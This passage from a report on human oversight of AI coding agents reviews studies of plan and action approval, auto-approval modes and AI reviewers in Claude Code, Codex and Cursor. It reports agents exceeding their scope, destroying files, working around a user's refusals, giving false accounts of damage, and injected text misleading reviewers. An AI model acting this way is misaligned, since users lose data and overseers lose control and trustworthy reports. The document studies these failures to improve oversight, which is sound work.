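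Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested, which agrees with the result of its experiment with 1,053 testers.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions of each kind. The two modes could be equally safe and still produce these percentages, as the invented numbers below show.

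| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Users chose between the modes themselves, so differences in their work or skill could affect the result in either direction. If they gave the agent longer and riskier tasks in auto mode, for example, the automated check would be better than the comparison suggests. The safety system might also flag more auto mode sessions in which nothing serious happened.

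"Manual approval" is also a misleading name for some of these sessions. Many users had rules that let Claude Code run Python or other programs without asking. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, but Manual mode still applies them. Unless Anthropic excluded sessions with such rules, some of the harm in the manual group may have come from commands that no person saw.

Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that an earlier version of the automated check had allowed, and found that the check had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A grading model might make the same mistake and leave those actions out of the count of unrequested harm. These omissions would favour auto mode because the harmful actions that get past its check tend to look authorised.

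The existing comparison doesn't separate sessions with an approved plan from those without one, so it can't show whether plans prevented any of this harm. A stronger test would randomly assign similar sessions to each mode, report serious harm per session, and have people check a sample of the grades. It could also ask half the users in each mode to approve a plan first.

### Public reports of damaged files

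In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and looked for the causes. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were auto-approved. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information about what would happen. Six reports involved both.

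A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. In one case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of shell code, with an option to skip future approvals for the editing command in that line.

Zhong and colleagues have no category for a user who saw a clear prompt and approved it without thinking. Their figures therefore can't show how often carelessness was to blame, or whether clearer prompts would have helped. They also don't show how often approval works, because a user who stops a bad deletion has little reason to report it. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then used an agent to label the full set and reviewed its work.

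Users caused problems less often than the technology did. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it, such as filters that the agent could get past, contributed to 218. Many reports had several causes. One user had turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

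Users couldn't fully reverse the damage in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which the researchers knew whether recovery was possible. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. A user who relies on the agent's final summary could therefore miss the damage.

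In 38 reports, the agent ignored the user's instructions, and in 28, the instructions were no longer in its working memory, for example because the software had condensed a long session.

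## What developers say about approving plans and actions

A log can show that the shop owner approved a plan within four seconds, but not why. They may have been in a hurry, trusted the agent or meant to check the result later. Interviews and surveys can supply those reasons. They also reveal what people expect an approved plan to do, which matters because some developers rely on the plan to decide how much of the finished work to read.

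### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees described four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What the shop owner could do |
|---|---|---|
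| A priori control | Set limits in advance, such as a list of files the agent must never delete | Forbid the agent to delete the old database |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into smaller parts | Agree on what counts as a duplicate customer |
| Real-time monitoring | Watched the agent and stopped it when it went wrong | Interrupt a failing export |
| Post hoc review | Read the finished code, ran tests or asked another model to check it | Look up a few customers on the new system |

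The researchers had asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the neat division partly reflects their questions.

Developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. For serious software, they usually gave it small tasks that took a minute or less, which left little to watch. Agents can now work much longer, so this finding may be out of date.

The developers put more effort into planning. They questioned the agent's choices, agreed on the structure of the solution with it and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves as a guide. One had learned not to leave these decisions to the agent after finding that it could make an important technical choice, forget it and choose something else hours later.

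Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give the agent. One imagined a plan to travel from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would hard-code that stop, but the developer wanted a setting for how long it should last. A reviewer could approve the plan without seeing any error, because the problem is in how the agent interprets it.

### Treating the plan as an account of the work

Some developers treated the plan as what Dhanorkar and colleagues call a "faithful proxy" for the agent's work. The researchers cite five of the 17 interviewees for this. When these developers reviewed finished work, they assumed the agent had followed the plan, so they could check the plan instead of reading all the code. One had built a series of documents, ending in a list of tasks the agent could "blindly follow".

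Another developer looked at the plan and said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between," but also said that only the end result mattered. Some apparent faith in the plan may therefore be a lack of interest in the agent's reasoning.

The assumption is risky, because agents in the tests by Oota and colleagues often skipped or reordered steps of their own plans. The assumption probably did less harm when tasks took a minute and plans were short.

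Felder and colleagues found more mixed views when they interviewed ten software practitioners before designing their planning tool. One barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the design in the plan. Another had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out. Several preferred to have the agent work in small steps and test each one.

Six of these ten practitioners said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through, and five said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them half an hour. The ten came from the researchers' professional networks, so these counts are a poor guide to how common skimming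 is.

Skimming both the plan and the code is dangerous. A person may approve the plan quickly because they expect to check the code, then rush the code check because they approved the plan. Skimming the plan is reasonable if they will read the code carefully, and a quick look at the code is less dangerous if they have studied the plan and can make the agent follow it.

Even people who read the plan often checked only whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its approach would work. One plan relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's internal documentation. Like the shop's billing program, it was missing from the plan because the agent didn't know about it.

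### Why some developers put most of their effort into the plan

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised their agents. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads, containing nearly 13,000 comments, about working with coding agents.

With older automation, a supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act directly on a plan written in ordinary language. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching." The developer can therefore use the same document to check the agent's intentions and to instruct it, so improving the document can help with both.

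Developers on Reddit also expected good plans to save them work later. One reported leaving agents to run for days without interruption. Others said a detailed plan led to fewer rounds of correction, or helped them understand the system before the agent changed anything. To find gaps, some had the agent interview them about the task, and others asked two models to write competing plans and criticise each other's.

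They used several methods to keep the agent to the plan:

- stating what the agent must *not* do, alongside the goals
- listing the files it may change
- defining in advance what counts as finished, such as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes"
- dividing the work into smaller pieces
- showing the agent the plan again at each step
- checking afterwards whether it had added work that wasn't in the plan

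The shop owner could define "finished" as the totals matching and the old database still existing. That would give the agent a clear stopping point before the irreversible step.

But most of these methods depend on the agent obeying written instructions, which it may gradually neglect. One developer contrasted such instructions with a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. "A hook is code; it fires every time," they wrote. A hook that blocked the deletion command would protect the shop better than an instruction to be careful, although the agent might still find another way to destroy the data.

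Liu and colleagues found that regular reminders reduced violations, which gives some experimental support for showing the plan again. But Park and colleagues leave to future research whether more planning reduces later corrections. The Reddit success stories are weak evidence, because nobody checked them. The researchers also picked the threads with the most passages about supervision, which probably favoured people who think hard about supervision.

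Not all developers concentrate on the plan. In the first 30 threads they analysed, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 171 users of coding agents who should do various jobs. For developing or critiquing a plan, 54% chose the human alone or mainly the human, and 31% wanted the work shared about equally. For the final judgment that a change was ready to ship, 86% chose the human. Developers seem more willing to share control of the plan than of the finished product.

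### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer who reviews code carefully may still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers about how they review code and how closely they follow the agent's actions. They ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants.

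The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed attention checks or had other clear problems. They then removed 251 responses from social media and referrals that took less than 13 minutes, and seven more after a manual review. This screening probably removed some honest people who answered quickly, and it can't guarantee that every remaining response came from a real developer. The main results pointed in the same direction among Prolific participants, none of whom had answered too quickly.

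Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other 97 developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So careful code review was not a reliable sign that a developer also examined the agent's actions.

The 61% may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. A developer who quickly approves requests to use the internet but studies every deletion would be included. For each type, between 21% and 36% of all respondents often approved requests without close review. The lowest figure, 21%, was for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and even that is worrying.

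Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production systems, without close review.

Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of the 147 who knew of a security problem, a privacy problem or a worrying practice connected with agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

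People who approve actions freely may experience more incidents, and those who work in riskier settings may hear about more of them, so the survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that warnings alone will make developers careful.

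### Why people click through

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, recruiting participants through professional contacts and social media. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. People could choose more than one answer.

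Practitioners gave four main reasons for paying less attention:

- **Familiarity.** About a third of survey respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.
- **Too many requests.** Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.
- **Time pressure.** One often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.
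- **A controlled environment.** Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked inside a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what it can damage.

The sandbox is the most sensible of these reasons, provided it contains nothing valuable and the agent can't get out. Familiarity can also be reasonable if the command really is the same as before, but being busy doesn't make a request safer.

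Habits that developers form when approving actions may also affect how they review plans. After answering many confirmation prompts, one practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues had stopped discussing the plan and just pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". This is only one person's account, but it suggests that unnecessary action prompts could weaken plan approval even if developers are rarely asked to approve a plan.

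### Agents that kept within their permissions but did too much

Developers can approve an agent's access to a folder without approving everything it could do there. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document without being asked.

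Neither agent needed to break a permission rule. The rules covered where an agent could work, but not the purpose of the work, which the developer cared about. If the shop's agent had permission to edit the website, it could connect the site to the new database and also rewrite the checkout page. A plan that limited the work to the connection settings would express the owner's intention more precisely, but something would still have to enforce that limit.

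A third interviewee had the opposite problem. After they refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on with the task. The developer believed Codex had worked around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had meant to set.

The researchers point out that refusing one action is different from ruling out an approach. If the shop owner refused a command to delete the old database, the agent might empty its tables instead. Rejecting the plan would give the owner a better chance to explain the broader objection, which is that the old data must remain usable.

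These accounts are personal recollections that the researchers didn't check against logs, but it seems common for agents to do extra work that developers don't want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they intervened because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Of those who intervened over extra changes, 59% wanted the agent to check with them when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

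### Where self-reports and usage records agree or clash

Self-reports are good evidence of people's reasons and expectations, but they can't establish what share of flaws people catch, because people can't report flaws they never noticed. People can also be wrong about their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer.

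Like the survey respondents who became less careful over time, experienced users in Anthropic's usage records relied more on auto-approval. The evidence on real-time monitoring is less consistent. The developers interviewed in 2025 rarely watched their agents, but 57% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the output and intervened when needed. In Anthropic's records, even experienced users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten. They could have watched often and still rarely interrupted, but the records can't show whether anyone was watching.

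In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70% of survey respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. The high approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't by itself contradict this, but only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people working in an artificial setting, so their results don't prove that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves. They are still a good reason not to rely on the survey answers to judge how well respondents would catch danger.

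The sources disagree in the opposite direction about plans. Anthropic treats the high rejection rate for plans as a sign of careful review, while most of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described shallow reading. Both could be true, because a quick skim is enough to notice that the agent has misunderstood a request and reject the plan, but noticing that a plan omits a backup takes more thought.

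A direct test would compare what developers say about their habits with logs of their approval decisions, including decisions on some plans and actions with known flaws. None of these interview and survey studies did this.

### Why developers may differ from other users

Almost all of this evidence comes from software developers, who have unusual advantages as approvers. They can usually restore earlier versions of their code, run tests and ask colleagues to review a change. Developers often accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they could reverse the work or inspect the code afterwards. The shop owner may not be able to reverse an agent's work or inspect its code.

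Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose experienced, heavy users and expect other people to find oversight harder. They are probably right when the work requires technical judgment. But developers see far more prompts than most people, so an office worker who approves one plan a week might not develop the same habit of clicking through them. However, if that plan includes an email to every customer, the worker can't test its effects first or take it back.

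## Changes to approval steps and what they achieve

Developers can often undo the results of a careless approval. For people who can't, some proposals are meant to make approvers more attentive, and others are meant to limit the damage when approvers miss something. Mitchell and colleagues collect many of these ideas in a position paper that reports no trials of its own.

The table gives the closest evidence for each change. "None identified" doesn't prove that nobody has run a trial.

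| Change | Tests on plan approval | Tests on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only about risky actions | None identified | A simulation of action approval, and company records |
| Stating assumptions and limits in the plan | None identified | Reviews of finished work, with mixed results |
| Keeping a way to undo the work | None identified | None identified with approvers |
| Making people think before they decide | One experiment, with conflicting results | An experiment with physicians, which found no benefit |
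| Planting flaws on purpose | None identified as a lasting practice | Single experiments on commands and code |
| Adding a second human reviewer | None identified | Cockpit research, which found a small benefit |

### Asking less often

The simplest change is to stop asking users to approve actions that can do little harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. An automated check reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

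Anthropic built this check in two stages. The first is a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and the second reviews whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, adding the second stage reduced interruptions by cutting the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. At those rates, the filter alone would stop 850 harmless actions and about 93 dangerous ones, while the full check would stop 40 harmless actions and 83 dangerous ones. The second stage avoids 810 needless blocks but lets about ten more dangerous actions through.

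Requests selected in this way also deserve more attention. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who must approve every action will see 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If they decide only on actions that the full check blocked, about one request in six will be dangerous. They are then less likely to start treating the requests as pointless, but they never see the dangerous actions that the check missed.

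Another approach is to ask only about actions that the user can't undo. In Anthropic's records from developers, these made up 0.8% of actions, so the number of requests could fall by more than 99%. But whether someone can undo an action often depends on what happened earlier. For example, deleting the shop's old database is irreversible only if the owner has no working backup. Anthropic now gives its check information of this kind. Before a command that could discard code changes, the check receives the current state of the project, including whether it contains unsaved work.

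A product could apply the same rule to plans, asking for approval before moving a database but not before changing a font. The evidence for asking less often still comes mainly from Turan's simulation of limited attention and from companies' records of their own products. A direct test would hide the same dangerous requests in a short list for some people and a long list for others, then compare how many each group stopped.

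### The database plan as an approval request

The shop's original plan listed six steps. It didn't mention what the agent had assumed, or that the last step was irreversible. A better request for the same work might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Result | The website will use the new database for all 6,000 customer records. The site will be offline for up to 15 minutes. |
| Scope | The agent may read the old database, write to the new one and edit the website's connection settings. It may not change other parts of the site, use a login the owner hasn't supplied, or copy records anywhere except the new service and the owner's backup drive. |
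| Assumption | Only the website uses the old database. The agent searched the website's code but has *not* checked any other program. |
| Decision for the owner | Some customers share an email address. The agent will copy their records unchanged and list them, unless the owner asks for a merge. |
| Steps | 1. Back up the old database and test the backup by restoring it. 2. Record which programs connect to the old database for a week. 3. Copy the records. 4. Compare the totals and 50 randomly chosen customers. 5. Pause orders, copy recent changes and switch the website over. |
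| Irreversible steps | None. The agent will need separate approval to delete the old database, at least 35 days after the switch. |
| Rollback | Reconnect the website to the old database. If customers have placed orders since the switch, copy those orders back first. |
| Stop and ask if | The totals differ, another program connects to the old database, the agent needs another login, a record would have to change, or the site is offline for more than 15 minutes. |

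The owner no longer has to spot the danger in merging duplicates, because the request presents merging as a choice. The line about assumptions gives them a reason to remember the billing program. If they don't, the record of connections may reveal it, although a week's record would miss a program that runs only at the end of the month.

Software can enforce some of these limits. The owner could give the agent a login that can read the old database but not delete it, and restrict where the agent can send data. Other limits depend on the agent's judgement. For example, it has to recognise that converting a date counts as changing a record.

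The closest test used the specification display in Magentic-UI, which listed requirements and assumptions next to finished work. People seemed to catch more wrong answers with it in one study, but not in the follow-up. A plan differs because the owner can still change an assumption before the agent acts on it.

This request is several times longer than the original, so it makes sense only for important tasks. The agent also writes the list of assumptions itself. A fixed line for what it hasn't checked should help with honest mistakes, but an agent trying to mislead the owner could fill it in falsely.

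### Keeping a way back

Reversibility is especially valuable because many of the other changes work only if the approver pays attention. A backup protects the owner even if they approve a bad plan without reading it.

But the owner has to notice the problem while the backup still exists. Suppose the billing program runs once a month. If the owner deletes the old database a day after the switch, the program has only about a one in 30 chance of running before then. Keeping the database for 35 days guarantees at least one run. Invoices might still go to old addresses that month, but the owner would find out in time to fix the cause.

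Rolling back also gets harder with time. A minute after the switch, the owner can reconnect the old database. A week later, the old database lacks a week of orders, and restoring it without copying them across would lose them. A product that offers an "undo" button should show what the user would lose by pressing it.

The backup should be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Keeping two systems costs money, and some actions can't be usefully undone. The owner can't recall an email to 6,000 customers or make a stranger forget the customers' addresses. For these actions, a person has to decide beforehand, or the agent can start by sending the email to ten customers and waiting.

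In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users often couldn't fully reverse the damage. This supports adding more checkpoints, but doesn't show how people would behave with them. Approvers might read plans less carefully if they know they can undo the result.

### Making people think before they decide

Cognitive forcing makes people do some thinking of their own before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe several versions:

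- The user records their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The user chooses whether and when to see the recommendation at all.
- At a high-stakes moment, the product asks a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- The agent offers several options instead of one to accept or reject.

Before showing the plan for the database move, the product could ask the owner to list every program that uses customer records. An owner who writes "website and billing" could then compare that list with the plan, which mentions only the website, instead of having to notice a gap in a plan that looks complete. Software could also point out the difference.

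The experiments so far give little reason for confidence, since the one on plans had conflicting results and the one with physicians found no benefit. But Ghosh and colleagues questioned people only after showing them the plan, so their experiment didn't test what happens when people write down their own requirements before seeing it.

Cognitive forcing also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction might remove the questions even if they prevented mistakes. If the questions appear before every small task, people will probably learn to type anything that gets them past the screen. Asking one specific question before an irreversible task seems likely to work better.

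### Planting flaws on purpose

A company can measure how well people review plans by planting flaws in some of them. Mitchell and colleagues call these flaws "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, move to other work or get more training. If an approver accepts a plan with a planted flaw, the software must stop the plan before the agent carries it out.

Planting flaws would also make them less rare, which could help approvers stay alert. If one real plan in 100 is seriously flawed, replacing one plan in 20 with a flawed test plan raises the share of flawed plans that the approver sees from 1% to about 6%.

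Planted flaws are better for judging an approval step than for judging an employee, because each person sees few of them. Someone who reviews 60 plans a month would see three of these tests, so ten tests would take more than three months. If they caught four of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A company that pooled 200 tests from many people could estimate an average rate of 40% to within about seven percentage points.

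Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvers with planted plans is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Approvers may also learn to recognise the tests instead of reading plans more carefully. If every planted plan deletes a backup, they will learn to spot deleted backups but may still miss a forgotten billing program.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers showed that a planted command can measure attention. It is less clear whether planting commands keeps people attentive over months. Programmers in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent flaws after they learned how well they had done, but the experiment covered only six tasks.

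Employers could also watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend more time on complex plans than on simple ones, and whether they ask more questions when the stakes are higher. These signs are easier to collect than results from planted flaws, but they are weaker evidence, because an expert might approve a sound plan quickly and a distracted person might leave it open for ten minutes.

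### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 40% of flawed plans and their mistakes are independent, they catch 64% between them. But both may miss the same flaws. If the second reviewer catches only 10% of what the first one missed, the total rises from 40% to 46%.

Research on cockpit crews suggests that the lower figure may be more realistic, unless the second reviewer knows something the first doesn't, as the shop's bookkeeper does. It would also help if the second reviewer commented before learning whether the owner approved the plan.

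Mitchell and colleagues go further and recommend that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve. That would change plan approval a great deal, since the approver is usually the person who wants the task done. A hospital or bank could appoint a separate reviewer for high-stakes plans, but a shop owner working alone could not. For small jobs, waiting for a reviewer would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

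### Automated review in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Many people now have another AI model as a second reviewer. Three coding products use one to review actions, and each gives its reviewer different information.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without automated review | Reading files and editing the project | Actions that its sandbox already permits | Many commands on an approved list or in a sandbox |
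| What the reviewer can use | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Messages from the user and agent, plus commands and their output | The action, the user's request and files in the project |
| What a block leads to | The agent looks for a safer way, or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer way, or asks the user | The agent often finds a safer way, and sometimes the user has to step in |

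*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated reviewer works at OpenAI. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests.

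Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The reviewer can open a file before deciding whether the agent may run it, which gives it an advantage over a person who sees only a prompt to run "script.py".

The products also differ in whether the reviewer receives the agent's messages. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its reviewer receives, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions. However, without the messages, Anthropic's reviewer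 could miss a limit that appears only in them, so a shop owner who wants it to consider a limit should type the limit themselves.

Anthropic commissioned the best comparative test from Trajectory Labs. The test used planted text to try to redirect the agent, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so there were very few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

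The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automated review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the review, so the sandbox may explain part of the drop. The test also excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

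Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could still mislead the Codex reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that the reviewer offers no reliable protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or cause harm inside the sandbox.

Users still decide what the agent is for and where it may work. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company lets Codex reach expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Codex, a user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again. In Claude Code, the reviewer will not approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

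The user also has to make their wishes clear, because the reviewers look for permission in what the user wrote. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project), and its reviewer would not treat that as permission to delete the shared copies on a server. Similarly, "move the database" shouldn't count as permission to delete the old one. But no reviewer can decide whether keeping the old database as a fallback is worth another month of hosting fees.

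Someone also has to check the reviewers. In an international report on research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight when AI systems oversee other AI systems. A company could have people examine a random sample of approved actions as well as the blocked ones, because checking only blocked actions would not reveal those the reviewer should have blocked but approved.

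### The dispute over what oversight requires

Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. It opposes rules that would require such approval, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends better ways to see what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them, and says companies should consider training models to recognise their own uncertainty.

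Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In its experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Together with the research on habituation, these findings make a strong case against asking people to approve every action.

The case that people will intervene in time is much weaker, because the records of interruptions don't show what share of harmful actions people stopped. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the work before releasing it. It expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it.

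Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities that Anthropic's approach depends on. To intervene well, people have to know what the agent has done, what it is about to do and what good work looks like. They lose track of the agent's work when they rarely have to step in, and their skills fade when they stop doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take overseers' needs as seriously as agents' capabilities, and employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

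They also describe how fatigue could worsen the effects of training on human approval. If a developer counts a tired person's quick approval as a success, training favours plans that are easier to skim, and the next tired person approves those even faster. Wen and colleagues' experiment makes part of this plausible, but it didn't test fatigue or plans.

Some of the other evidence is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of skill and vigilance, reports by people who use agents, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Writing an essay with AI is very different from approving a plan, so the essay result alone doesn't show that approvers miss more flaws after a year.

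One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. That is a good answer for action approval, but it is less convincing for a plan that the owner can read before any work begins and take a day to consider.

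A harder objection to the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose is that people avoid steps that slow them down. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One had given it standing permission to start another copy of Codex with its protections off. If thoughtful questions and enforced breaks lead people to grant similarly broad permissions, users could end up with less oversight than before. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike some of the measures, but they have no trial showing that people would keep using them.

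Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits set in advance, automated checks and reviewing related actions together, all of which reduce the number of approval prompts. They mainly disagree with Anthropic about whether people will stay able to intervene without deliberate effort to preserve their skills. Researchers could test this by following two groups of approvers for a year, with only one group regularly planning tasks without an agent, and then giving both groups the same flawed plans.

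Microsoft's approach gives the model more of the responsibility. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released a 37-page draft code in September, intended to guide its models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

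This addresses a real problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a developer believed Codex had worked around several refusals. If a model fails a task instead of working around a refusal, a person's "no" has more effect. But the draft only describes intended behavior, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so it is not evidence that models will behave this way. Obedience also doesn't help an owner who approves the wrong plan.

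It can also be hard to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. OpenAI instructs Codex not to pursue a denied outcome by other means, but allows it to continue in a way that is "materially safer". If the owner refuses to let the agent delete the old database, archiving it on another server might be a legitimate alternative or a workaround, depending on why the owner refused.

An agent can also do damage by stopping a task at the wrong moment. The approval request above reduces this risk by leaving the old database in place and including instructions for reconnecting it. An agent that may have to stop at any time needs such instructions for each stage of the work.
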